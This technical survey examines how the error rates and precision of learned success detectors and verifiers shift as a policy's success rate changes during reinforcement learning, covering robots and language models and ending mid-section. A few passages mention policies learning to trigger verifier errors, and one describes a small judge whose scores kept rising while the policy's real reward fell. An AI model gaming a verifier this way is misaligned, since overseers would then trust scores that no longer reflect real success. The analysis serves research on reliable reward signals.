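# Label Shift in Learned Success Detectors as a Policy's Success Rate Changes

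## Success detectors and the changing success rate

A success detector is a learned classifier that judges whether an attempt at a task succeeded. It takes a statement of the task and a record of the attempt, such as a video of a robot arm trying to put a carrot on a plate, and returns either a score between 0 and 1 or a yes or no. The attempts come from a policy, which is the program, nearly always a neural network, that chooses a robot's next movement or a language model's next word. One complete attempt is called an episode. For a robot, an episode is a rollout, which runs from the starting position until the arm finishes or runs out of time. For a language model, it is one response to one prompt, and the detector is usually a second model, called a verifier, that judges whether the response is correct.

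Detectors exist mostly because reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that scores how well the policy did and that the policy learns to increase. In a physics simulator, software can look up where the objects are and compute the reward exactly. Camera images of a real table don't provide those positions directly. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, observed that people often find it easier to say whether an outcome is a success than to write a program that can tell. They trained a small network for each task, starting from photographs of the completed task. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, instead gave footage of the attempt to a general vision-language model, which reads images and text together, and asked whether the attempt succeeded. A recent detector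 of this kind, described in Chen's *RoboJev* (2026), reads the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames and the last frame from any extra cameras, and outputs the probability that the task was complete at the end.

### From a verdict to a reward

The simplest way to turn a classifier's score into a reward is to apply a threshold. *PAKT* (2026), which covers assembly tasks such as peg insertion, uses a separate classifier for each task to score the current camera images, and the reward is 1 if the score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues instead used the logarithm of the classifier's probability of success as the reward. This reward is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls steeply as the probability drops, so the robot can get slightly more reward as the scene comes to resemble the goal.

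Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, trained robot policies inside a world model, a video generator that predicts what the camera would see after each movement. For tasks without simulator labels, they had a large vision-language model judge each generated video five times and recorded the majority verdict as 1 or 0. They then subtracted the batch average and divided by the batch standard deviation, so the reward depends on how an attempt compares with the rest of its batch. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, use a model that estimates progress at every timestep on a scale from −100 to 100 instead of giving a yes/no verdict. The clipped and rescaled estimate is the reward. The detector can also control when an attempt ends. In the *Robometer* experiments of Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), a mistaken yes both rewards the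 policy and stops the episode.

Systems also use a detector's verdicts to filter training data, rank policies and trigger retries, and they typically treat those verdicts as ground truth (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026, *FailBench*).

A single robot-learning experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of rollouts, too many for people to judge themselves. Singh and colleagues gave their robot 80 example photographs per task and had people label only 0.2% to 0.4% of the images it saw during learning. The robot requested 25 labels over about 6,200 timesteps while learning to push a mug onto a coaster, 50 over 25,000 while learning to drape a cloth, and 75 over 19,000 while learning to shelve a book. It requested labels for the images with the highest scores, which helps catch false successes but makes the labelled images a poor sample of ordinary behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found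 varied, labelled failures so hard to collect on real robots that they used an off-the-shelf model there, with no task-specific training.

Engineers usually train a success detector on source episodes labeled by experts, then use it to label target episodes that have no labels. Problems arise when the share of successes differs between the two sets.

### Error rates and precision

The success rate, s, is the true share of successful episodes in a given set; statisticians also call it the prevalence or the class prior. The apparent success rate, q, is the share that the detector labels as successful. An engineer watching a training run sees q but can't see s without checking episodes by hand.

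Two numbers describe how a yes/no detector errs. The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of real successes that it accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it accepts. Youden's index, J, is the difference:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect detector has J = 1, and a coin flip has J = 0. If the detector outputs a score, users choose the cut-off, and raising the cut-off lowers both TPR and FPR.

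Some papers reverse the convention. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), for instance, treats failure as the positive class because its subject is alarms. Its TPR is the share of failures caught, which is 1 − FPR in the terms used here. J is the same under either convention.

Many papers give only balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. J is twice the balanced accuracy, minus one. Navasardyan and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because a model can score well on plain accuracy by guessing whichever answer is more common. For example, if 2% of episodes succeed, a detector that rejects everything is 98% accurate. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) avoids plain accuracy as a headline figure for the same reason.

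None of this answers the question that matters most when a verdict becomes a reward: given that the detector accepted an episode, how likely is it that the episode succeeded? That probability is the precision, and it depends on s. Accepted episodes come from two places. Real successes make up a share s of all episodes, and the detector accepts a fraction TPR of them. Failures make up 1 − s, and it accepts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives the apparent success rate:

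q = TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s)

Bayes' rule then says that precision is the real successes' part of that sum:

precision = (TPR × s) / (TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s))

Take a detector with TPR 0.95 and FPR 0.05, so that J is 0.90. This will be the running example. Out of 1,000 episodes at three different success rates, it accepts the following:

| Success rate s | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted | Apparent rate q | Precision |
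|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 19 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 0.068 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 190 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 760 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The detector and its 95% accuracy are the same in every row. But when successes are rare, almost three of every four episodes it accepts are failures, and the apparent success rate is more than three times the true one. At s = 0.80, false acceptances are rare and the apparent rate is slightly too low.

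The odds that an accepted episode is a real success equal the odds before the verdict, s/(1 − s), multiplied by TPR/FPR. In the running example that multiplier is 19, so a yes is strong evidence of success. But at s = 0.02 the odds before the verdict are 1 to 49, and a yes raises them only to 19 to 49. Precision exceeds one half only when s exceeds 0.05.

A J of 0.90 is about what Chen reports for RoboJev on a familiar robot, with 95.2% balanced accuracy over 268 test episodes. The test was more favorable than deployment would be, since most of its tasks also appear in the training data and Chen looked at the test sets while building the model. On 459 episodes from laboratories and robots outside the robot-specific training data, balanced accuracy was 78.2%, or a J of about 0.56. Navasardyan and colleagues tested thirteen detectors on 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources, and the best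 averaged 77% balanced accuracy, or a J of about 0.54. On assembly tasks where success depends on whether two parts have made contact, no detector exceeded 60% balanced accuracy.

The running example is thus optimistic. A detector with a TPR of 0.77 and an FPR of 0.23 has a precision of 0.06, 0.46 and 0.93 at the three success rates in the table. In practice, the false positive and false negative rates are probably not equal, as they are here, because Navasardyan and colleagues also found a bias toward predicting success when the footage is ambiguous.

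### How the success rate moves during training

A policy's success rate changes during training because training is meant to raise it. Zhang and colleagues report success rates for PutCarrot, a task in which a robot arm must put a carrot on a plate. After learning to imitate human demonstrations, the policy succeeded 29.2% of the time. Three rounds of reinforcement learning, each continuing from the last, raised the rate to 43.0%, 45.8% and then 54.2%.

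With the running example's detector, precision rises from 0.89 to 0.96 over the series, a modest change. With the weaker detector (TPR 0.77, FPR 0.23), it rises from 0.58 to 0.80, so about two in five rewarded episodes would be failures at the start.

These percentages come from the SimplerEnv simulator, but the detector scored videos from the world model. From the second round on, Zhang and colleagues also started episodes from scenes where the policy had earned low rewards. The success rate among the episodes the detector scored was therefore probably lower than in SimplerEnv, and it may not have risen as smoothly.

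Policies trained from scratch pass through a much wider range of success rates. In the main experiments of Schroeder and colleagues, the robot begins with random actions, so successes are at first rare or absent. With SOLE-R1's rewards, it reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks. In another experiment, they steered an already trained policy toward a goal in a cluttered scene, and success rose from 2% to a median of 12%. For the running example, that increase would raise precision from 0.28 to 0.72. Precision changes fastest at low success rates, when training most depends on identifying which of the few accepted attempts were real successes.

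The share of successes in the detector's training set, meanwhile, is fixed when the set is assembled. Zhang and colleagues trained one detector on 5,000 episodes from a single policy checkpoint that succeeded about 45% of the time. They trained another on equal numbers of episodes from that checkpoint and one that succeeded about 70% of the time, so roughly 57% of its training episodes were successes. If the proportions of successes and failures change but each class looks the same as before, the change is called label shift. The arithmetic above also assumes that TPR and FPR stay constant, but training a policy against a detector can change them.

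### Other sources of mismatch

Policy improvement is only one reason the success rate can differ between training and use. The people who build the detector often set the training rate by hand. Chen weights rare outcomes up and common ones down within each data source, limiting the weights to between 0.25 and 4, and the detectors in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* also use class balancing. Balancing is reasonable because a classifier trained mostly on successes can do well by always predicting success, but it makes the scores fit a success rate of about one half.

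Chen's balancing is also incomplete. Sources with only successes or only failures keep a weight of 1, including 4,144 successful episodes from the DROID dataset. Some of the failures are successful videos that were cut short or paired with the wrong instruction. This makes it hard to state exactly what success rate such a detector has learned.

Test sets are built the same way. Navasardyan and colleagues drew successes and failures in roughly equal numbers where the sources allowed it, and ended with 54% failures. This is sensible for comparing detectors. But the detector in the running example has a precision of 0.95 on a half-and-half test set, and that figure would be far too high for a policy with 2% success.

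When a policy is improving, the success rate in its replay buffer lags behind its current success rate. Many robot-learning algorithms store past experience in a buffer and keep learning from it, so a batch mixes episodes from the current policy with episodes from earlier, less successful ones. A buffer with equal numbers of episodes from the four PutCarrot policies would have a success rate of 43%, while the newest policy's was 54.2%. Importance weighting, which reweights old samples to match how often the current policy would produce them, can in principle remove the gap. Singh and colleagues left it out when they drew negative examples for their classifier from the buffer, citing earlier work that had found it unnecessary. Their best-performing method treats everything in the buffer as a negative example, so as the policy improves, more of these negatives are actually successes.

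The success rate also varies between tasks at any one moment. Before reinforcement learning, one of Zhang and colleagues' policies stacked a green block on a yellow one 18.1% of the time, put the carrot on the plate 29.2% of the time and put an eggplant in a basket 63.9% of the time. A single detector with the running example's error rates would have a precision of 0.81 on the blocks and 0.97 on the eggplant. The average success rate over all the tasks, 38.9%, describes none of them well. A language model's success rate similarly varies between prompts, so a batch of hard questions has a lower success rate than a batch of easy ones even if the policy has not changed.

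Finally, a detector may score single frames instead of whole episodes. PAKT's classifiers score the current observation, Singh and colleagues' experts labelled single images, and SOLE-R1 scores every timestep. Suppose each episode has 100 frames and a successful one shows the finished task only in the last five. If a policy succeeds in 80% of its episodes, 4% of its frames show success. With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 per frame, precision is 0.44 for frames, compared with 0.99 for whole episodes at the same error rates.

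Small per-frame errors also add up over an episode. If a single positive frame marks the episode as a success, a false positive rate of 0.1% per frame gives a failed 100-frame episode nearly a 10% chance of being accepted, assuming independent errors. The true chance would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so their errors tend to occur together.

Judging only the last frame avoids that accumulation but discards evidence from earlier frames. When Chen gave RoboJev only final frames on the unfamiliar robots and laboratories, its AUROC (the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure) was 0.776, compared with 0.890 when it had ten frames.

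## When an improving policy causes label shift and when it does not

A detector's TPR and FPR stay the same as a policy improves if the policy succeeds and fails in the same ways as before and only the ratio of successes to failures changes. If its successes or failures start to look different, at least one of the two rates usually changes. An engineer can't determine which has happened from the success rate alone.

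### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the record of an episode that the detector receives, and let y be the true outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives how often each record occurs together with each outcome, and it factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(y) is the success rate. P(x | y) gives the two class-conditional distributions of records, one for successful episodes and one for failed episodes. P(x) is the distribution of records across all episodes, and P(y | x) is the probability that an episode with record x succeeded.

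Label shift changes P(y) and keeps P(x | y):

P_target(x, y) = P_target(y) × P_source(x | y)

Suppose a robot puts a carrot on a plate by lowering it from above, and fails either by missing the grasp or by dropping the carrot short of the plate. After training, it makes the same successful movement more often, and both kinds of failure become rarer by the same factor. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved that a fixed classifier's error rates stay the same in this case. This is because the verdict depends on the outcome only through the record of the attempt, and the records of successes and of failures each have the same distribution as before. Their method for recovering the target success rate from the detector's verdicts, black-box shift estimation (BBSE), relies on the error rates staying the same.

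Covariate shift changes the mix of records and keeps the chance of success given the record:

P_target(x, y) = P_target(x) × P_source(y | x)

Suppose a model forecasts success from the first camera frame for a policy that has stopped learning. The policy succeeds in 70% of tidy scenes and 20% of cluttered ones. If the target episodes include a larger share of cluttered scenes, the overall success rate falls, but the policy still succeeds in 70% of tidy scenes.

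An improving policy tends to break the assumption that the same image always implies the same chance of success. Suppose the arm hides the plate in the last frame of 10% of successes and 10% of failures. Such a frame gives no evidence either way, so the chance that the episode succeeded equals the policy's success rate. If that rate rises from 29% to 54% under label shift, so does the chance that an episode ending in this frame succeeded. Lipton and colleagues give the example of pneumonia, which a cough indicates more strongly during an epidemic than at other times.

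The remaining possibility is class-conditional change, where P(x | y) itself differs:

P_target(x, y) = P_target(y) × P_target(x | y), with P_target(x | y) ≠ P_source(x | y)

If the robot starts pushing the carrot up over the rim of the plate, its successes look different from its earlier ones. TPR can then change even if the success rate does not.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that covariate shift and label shift can both hold when the input fully determines the label. This is often the case for verifiers of language model responses. A given response to a maths question is right or wrong whichever policy wrote it, so P(y | x) is always 0 or 1 and never changes. But verifiers misjudge some kinds of response more often than others, so TPR and FPR still change if the policy starts to write more of those.

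Some methods don't distinguish between the categories of shift. In *Time-Varying Propensity Score to Bridge the Gap between the Past and Present*, Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2022) weight old data by how likely it would be now, and they tested this on simulated robots whose data drifts as the policy changes. Their method assumes that the drift is gradual. Correcting a detector without target labels requires a more specific assumption, since Lipton and colleagues point out that the problem is impossible without some assumption about what the source and target share.

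### Does success cause what the camera sees?

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argued that the kind of shift depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect does not depend on how often each cause occurs. If the input causes the label, a change in the input distribution leaves P(y | x) unchanged, which is covariate shift. If the label causes the input, a change in label frequencies leaves P(x | y) unchanged, which is label shift. They call predicting a cause from its effect anticausal, and their example is handwriting, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. According to a later review, *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), classifiers more often solve anticausal problems than causal ones.

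The policy's movements and the physics of the table produce both the video of an episode and its outcome, so the policy is their common cause. The last frame fits the anticausal pattern, in which the outcome causes what the camera records. A carrot lying on the plate makes that frame look as it does, and the camera works the same way however often carrots land there. But most of the video shows the arm moving before there is any outcome to cause it, whereas a disease exists before its symptoms. Schölkopf and colleagues, citing earlier work by Storkey, mention that when two data sets come from different values of a common cause, P(cause) and P(effect | cause) can both change. Two checkpoints of one policy are two such values, so the success rate and P(video | outcome) can both change between them.

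For a verifier that reads text, the causal direction is reversed. The response determines whether the answer is correct, so under the causal reading, we should expect covariate shift.

The assumption of an independent mechanism is plausible for what Schölkopf and colleagues call "a mechanism of nature that does not care what we feed into it". Cameras and lighting fit that description, but a policy in training doesn't, because training changes how it succeeds. The causal argument therefore supports label shift only for the last step, from the final arrangement of the objects to their image. Whether the policy still reaches the same arrangements by the same routes depends on the training method.

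### The exact case

Many methods, especially those for language models, train the policy to earn reward without straying far from the initial policy, π0. They maximise

E[r(x)] − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

The first term is the average reward of the new policy π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over episodes from π of the log of the ratio of each episode's probability under π to its probability under π0. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from π0.

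Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what happens without the penalty: the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward outputs, and a language model may end up repeating a few sentences. With the penalty, the best policy is

π*(x) = π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for whole episodes of an agent. Rearranging the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*.

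So the optimum reweights the episodes that the initial policy already produced. Now let r be the true outcome, 1 or 0. Every success gets the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, and every failure gets the factor 1/Z. Within the successes the common factor cancels, so their relative frequencies stay as they were, and the same goes for the failures. Only the success rate changes, and its odds grow by a fixed multiple:

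s_new / (1 − s_new) = exp(1/β) × s_old / (1 − s_old)

This is exactly label shift. The PutCarrot policy's rise from 29.2% to 54.2% multiplies its odds of success by 2.87, which corresponds to a β of about 0.95. If the rise had followed the formula, every kind of success would have become 1.86 times as common and every kind of failure 0.65 times as common. Several rounds of training, each starting from the previous policy, would only multiply these factors together.

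The result holds only if the reward has one value for all successes and another for all failures. A per-timestep penalty favours quick successes over slow ones, which changes what the average success looks like. The reward must also be based on the true outcome rather than the detector's output, because otherwise the formula would upweight both successes and the failures that the detector accepts.

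*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses a simpler method, which is to collect episodes, keep the successes and train the policy to imitate the actions in them. Language model developers do this when they fine-tune a model on its own correct answers, and some robotics groups do it with a success detector as the filter. In text generation, each new word is added to the text so far, so nothing random happens after the policy's choice. Russo shows that in this setting the imitating policy produces episodes with the same distribution as the old policy's successes.

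With a true yes/no reward, the reweighted policy π* is a mixture of the old policy and a policy that produces only the old policy's successes. As β shrinks to zero, only the old successes remain. A mixture of 64.7% ordinary old episodes and 35.3% old successes would give PutCarrot its 54.2% success rate.

### What the exact case requires

The policy has to be able to produce the reweighted distribution. Korbak and colleagues warn that a language model with a given set of parameters may not be able to represent the target. A neural network doesn't store its episodes separately, so making one success more likely also changes the probability of similar episodes, including some failures. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained robot policies in two ways. In one, they froze the policy and trained only a selector that picks one of 24 fixed noise inputs for it. For their drawer task,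 the formula gives the best selector exactly, apart from estimation error. In the other, they fine-tuned all 251.7 million parameters. They call the formula a first-order description of this second case, because fine-tuning also creates new behaviour.

The policy's choices must also determine the result without chance intervening. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that the reweighting is exact when the environment is deterministic. In a stochastic environment, the reweighted distribution has luckier transitions as well as better actions, and a policy controls only the actions. Russo likewise notes that selecting successes also selects "lucky draws" that imitation cannot reproduce.

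Suppose a robot uses grasp A, which works 80% of the time, and grasp B, which works 20% of the time, equally often. It then imitates its successes, 80% of which used grasp A:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes using grasp A | 50% | 80% |
| Success rate | 50% | 68% |
| Successes that used grasp A | 80% | 94% |
| Failures that used grasp A | 20% | 50% |

Both class-conditional distributions have changed. If the detector accepts 15% of failed A grasps and 2.5% of failed B grasps, its FPR rises from 0.05 to about 0.09 even though the detector is unchanged.

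Levine's reweighted distribution also favours starting states from which success is likely, while a real policy gets the same scenes or prompts as before. The exact result therefore holds for each prompt separately, but not for all prompts pooled together. Suppose an easy prompt with 80% success and a hard one with 20% are equally common, and multiply the odds of success on both by 4. The success rates become 94% and 50%. The easy prompt's share of all successes drops from 80% to 65%, and its share of all failures drops from 20% to 11%.

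Two experiments give some evidence of how far real policies depart from the exact case. In the first, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using the simulator's task-completion signal as the reward. Success rose by 13.9 points from 17.2%. The robot initially opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of episodes. Label shift would have shrunk every kind of failure by the same factor, so wrong-drawer failures would have fallen by 2.4 points. They instead rose by 1.6 points (95% interval −2.0 to +5.2), and their share of all failures went from 17% to about 23%. The predicted fall lies just outside the interval, but the success gain is uncertain too, so this is weak evidence against pure label shift. In the second experiment, which started from a different policy, the predicted fall was 2.9 points and the measured fall was 1.6 ± 2.9, which is consistent with label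 shift. However, that experiment rewarded increments of progress, so it did not use the plain yes/no reward that the exact case needs.

### Four hard cases

When a robot learns a new way of succeeding, such as pushing the carrot over the rim, P(x | success) changes, so the label shift assumption no longer holds. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses the term "manifestation shift" for the medical equivalent, in which a disease starts to look different. The reweighting formula can't produce a new way of succeeding, because an episode with zero probability under π0 keeps zero probability. New ways come from exploration and from how networks generalise.

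If the detector accepts 95% of the old successes but only 60% of the new kind, and the new kind makes up half of all successes, TPR falls from 0.95 to 0.78. FPR stays the same only if failed pushes look like the old failures, which is doubtful. Covariate shift may still hold here, since a carrot on the plate counts as success however it got there. But Schölkopf and colleagues caution that even when P(y | x) is unchanged, a rule learned from finite data may fit well only where the training inputs were common.

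**Some failures disappear and others stay.** Suppose the running example's FPR of 0.05 is an average over two kinds of failure. Nine in ten failures are obvious, such as a carrot on the floor, and the detector accepts 1% of them. One in ten is a near miss, such as a carrot leaning on the rim, and the detector accepts 41% of those. If the policy stops producing near misses but still produces obvious failures, FPR falls to 0.01. If it instead produces fewer obvious failures, until half of its failures are near misses, FPR rises to 0.21. At a 50% success rate, precision would be 0.99 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. There is no reason for TPR to change in either case.

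P(x | failure) has changed only because the proportions of the kinds of failure have changed. *Domain Adaptation in Highly Imbalanced and Overlapping Datasets* (2020) handles this by splitting classes into sub-classes, which reduces the change to label shift. This works if someone can list the kinds of failure and tell them apart.

In Luo and colleagues' stacking task, training on the true outcome eliminated stacks of the wrong cube, which had made up about 20% of episodes. In one arrangement of the cubes, the detector Robometer had scored those wrong stacks above real successes on average, so eliminating them would lower its FPR. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures, which Robometer also scored highly, became a larger share of all failures, which would raise the FPR.

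A new camera changes how episodes become images, even if the physical episodes stay the same. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this acquisition shift, with a new scanner as the typical case. Both class-conditional image distributions change, so TPR and FPR can both move, in directions that the success rate doesn't determine. The covariate shift assumption, that the probability of success given an image stays fixed, can also fail. If the new angle hides the gap between two parts, an image that used to show they were assembled may now be ambiguous.

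Policy improvement doesn't change a laboratory's cameras, but the laboratory can easily change them during a long project. Balanced accuracy on labelled episodes can help detect shifts other than label shift, because it stays constant under label shift. RoboJev's lower balanced accuracy on unfamiliar robots therefore can't come from a different success rate alone.

**Success rises only on easy tasks.** *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes this kind of change, in which the chance of each label shifts by different amounts in different groups, while the remaining features keep their distribution given both the group and the label. The groups are age bands in the paper's medical example and would be tasks for a robot.

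Suppose a policy attempts two tasks equally often. It puts an eggplant in a basket 63.9% of the time and stacks blocks 18.1% of the time, and training raises its success rate on the eggplant task to 90% without helping on the blocks. Label shift holds within the eggplant task, and nothing has changed within the blocks task. Label shift fails for the two tasks pooled, because the blocks' share of failures rises from 69% to 89%. If the detector has a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.02 on the eggplant task, and 0.85 and 0.10 on the blocks task, its pooled TPR rises from 0.95 to 0.96 and its pooled FPR from 0.076 to 0.091. The pooled figures alone would suggest that the detector had become more likely to accept failures, even though its error rates on each task have not changed.

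## Which uses of a detector depend on the success rate

Under label shift, only the success rate s changes, and whether that causes harm depends on how the detector is used. Reinforcement learning mostly compares episodes, and those comparisons still hold when s changes. Filtering data, stopping an episode and reporting progress all depend on how likely a yes is to be correct, which changes with s.

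### A yes/no verdict as the reward

Let the reward r be 1 if the detector accepts the episode and 0 if it doesn't. A success then earns TPR on average and a failure earns FPR, so the policy's average reward is the apparent success rate q, which rearranges to

E[r] = FPR + J × s

A policy's average reward from the detector is FPR + J × its success rate, where J = TPR − FPR. As long as J is positive, a policy that succeeds more often earns more on average, even when most of the episodes the detector accepts are failures.

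Policy-gradient methods, the most common way to train on such a reward, make each sampled episode more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. The baseline is often the average reward of the batch. With q as the baseline, a success has an average advantage of J × (1 − s) and a failure has an average of −J × s. If the reward were the true outcome, they would be 1 − s and −s. The baseline therefore removes the FPR, and the detector's errors shrink both average advantages by the same factor, J.

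At 2% success, the detector in the running example (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05) accepts 19 successes and 49 failures out of 1,000 episodes, so the baseline is 0.068. The advantages of the 49 accepted failures sum to +45.7, but the 931 rejected failures outweigh them with advantages that sum to −63.3. Failures therefore get a total advantage of −17.6, and successes get +17.6.

The cancellation holds only on average, and with few episodes the noise can hide it. A low success rate doesn't change the expected direction of learning, but it makes that direction much harder to measure. To tell apart two policies that both succeed about 2% of the time, an engineer needs about four times as many episodes with this detector's verdicts as with true outcomes, and about 32 times as many with the weaker detector (TPR 0.77, FPR 0.23). At 20% success, the factors are 1.4 and 4.8.

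The gradient's direction can be trusted only if a detector's errors depend on nothing but the true outcome. Label shift keeps the average error rates fixed, but a detector can still accept the same kind of failure every time, and the gradient then favours that kind over other failures. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of language-model verifiers, uses this distinction to separate random errors from systematic ones. The results below concern random errors unless stated otherwise, and a later section covers errors that policies learn to trigger.

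The factor J appeared in reinforcement learning before language-model verifiers did. Gupta and Joshi find it in earlier work as the determinant of the reward confusion matrix, the two-by-two table of how often each true reward is observed as each possible value. Wang, Liu and Li's *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2020), from the same line of work, proposed estimators for deep reinforcement learning that tolerate errors in the observed reward.

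### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Many language-model developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. For a yes/no reward, that standard deviation depends on the apparent success rate q and equals √(q(1 − q)).

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that for large groups the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of an incorrect one by

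J / √(q(1 − q))

With the true outcome as reward, the gap would be 1/√(s(1 − s)). The detector's errors shrink GRPO's learning signal by the ratio of the two gaps. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the same ratio scales the whole gradient for a given prompt. For Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips dividing by the standard deviation, they find that the errors multiply the gradient by exactly J.

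| Success rate s | GRPO, running example | GRPO, weaker detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

Dr. GRPO's factors would be 0.90 and 0.54 in every row. With GRPO, an imperfect verifier therefore slows learning most on prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Rad and colleagues suggest that a J of 0.5 means roughly twice as many training steps. That estimate is correct when the success rate is near 50%, but with both error rates at 0.25 and a success rate of 2%, the signal is 16% of its size with an error-free verifier, and the slowdown is closer to sixfold.

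When there is no penalty for departing from the initial policy, Rad and colleagues' model predicts that random errors change only the speed of learning if J is positive, so the policy ends up where true rewards would have taken it. If J is zero, the policy doesn't learn, and if J is negative, it learns to fail.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove, however, that GRPO with a KL penalty settles at a strictly lower success rate when the reward is noisy. The reweighting formula for the optimal policy gives a rough estimate of the drop. With a noisy reward, successes earn only J more than failures on average, so the odds of success grow by a factor of exp(J/β) instead of exp(1/β). The β that took PutCarrot from 29.2% to 54.2% with a perfect reward would take it to 51.6% with the running example and to 42.2% with the weaker detector, and more training wouldn't close the gap.

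El Mansouri and colleagues replace r with (r − FPR)/J, whose average equals the true outcome. The baseline already removes the FPR, so for Dr. GRPO the correction only divides the reward signal by J. Apart from the overall step size, that is the same as multiplying the penalty weight β by J. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel the correction, so there they replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be under true outcomes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a similar correction that needs both error rates and another that needs only the false negative rate. The second was more stable under heavier noise.

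### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the role of J by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random and measured the share of 594 other problems the model solved at the first attempt. The untrained model solved about 12.8%. After two passes through the training problems, with five runs per setting, it solved 20.8% with clean verdicts, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J = −0.1.

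The ordering fits the theory, but the last result is too extreme, because a J of −0.1 should cause only a slow decline. Rad and colleagues suspect that responses grew until they hit the length limit and received zero reward. If so, the true J was lower than the −0.1 they had set.

El Mansouri and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with Dr. GRPO. Clean rewards gave 74.3% accuracy. Rewards with an FPR of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2 gave 69.4%, and rates of 0.4 and 0.5 gave 48.4%. Their correction raised these to 71.2% and 56.3%. With Llama-3.2-1B, the corrected run under mild noise reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for clean rewards. They suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. In theory the two runs should be equally accurate, so variation between runs could also explain the gap.

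Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared different patterns of verifier error. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, or −0.25 if the response had no code block. They corrupted the test results during training but not the penalty, then scored the policy on 90 other problems using uncorrupted test results.

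The main experiment flipped all the test results for a group of 16 responses together with probability p, so both error rates were p and J was 1 − 2p. Averaged over two late evaluations, the policy's reward stayed within 1 point of the clean baseline of 0.890 for p up to 0.20, and was 2.0 points lower at p = 0.30. These are averages over three to six runs, and the 95% interval at p = 0.20 runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The best reward during training fell by 8.3 points at p = 0.40. At p = 0.50, where the verdicts carry no information but the format penalty still does, it fell from 0.900 to 0.599, which is above the untrained model's 0.487.

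Flipping a whole group is an unusually mild kind of error. It reverses every advantage in the group without changing the standard deviation, so the average advantage is exactly 1 − 2p times the clean one at any success rate. Flipping single responses changes both the ranking within a group and its standard deviation. With p = 0.10, the best reward was 0.891 for whole-group flips, 0.864 when Plesner and colleagues flipped single responses, and 0.854 when they flipped single test results, though the last two figures come from only two runs each. A real verifier that misreads one response at a time is probably closer to these last two cases than to the main experiment.

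Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best reward was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision.

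Plesner and colleagues warn against concluding that low precision ruined the smaller judge's policy, because precision depends on the prevalence of correct responses. They measured each judge on the responses of the policy it had trained, so a policy that gets worse lowers its judge's precision even if the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. Separating the two effects would require running both judges on the same set of responses.

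### False positives against false negatives

J weights both kinds of error equally, so accepting an extra 10% of failures lowers it as much as rejecting an extra 10% of successes. In several experiments, though, false positives did more harm. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target and randomly flipped some of its rewards. The arm still learned when a very large share of successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply as they raised the share of failures that earned a reward.

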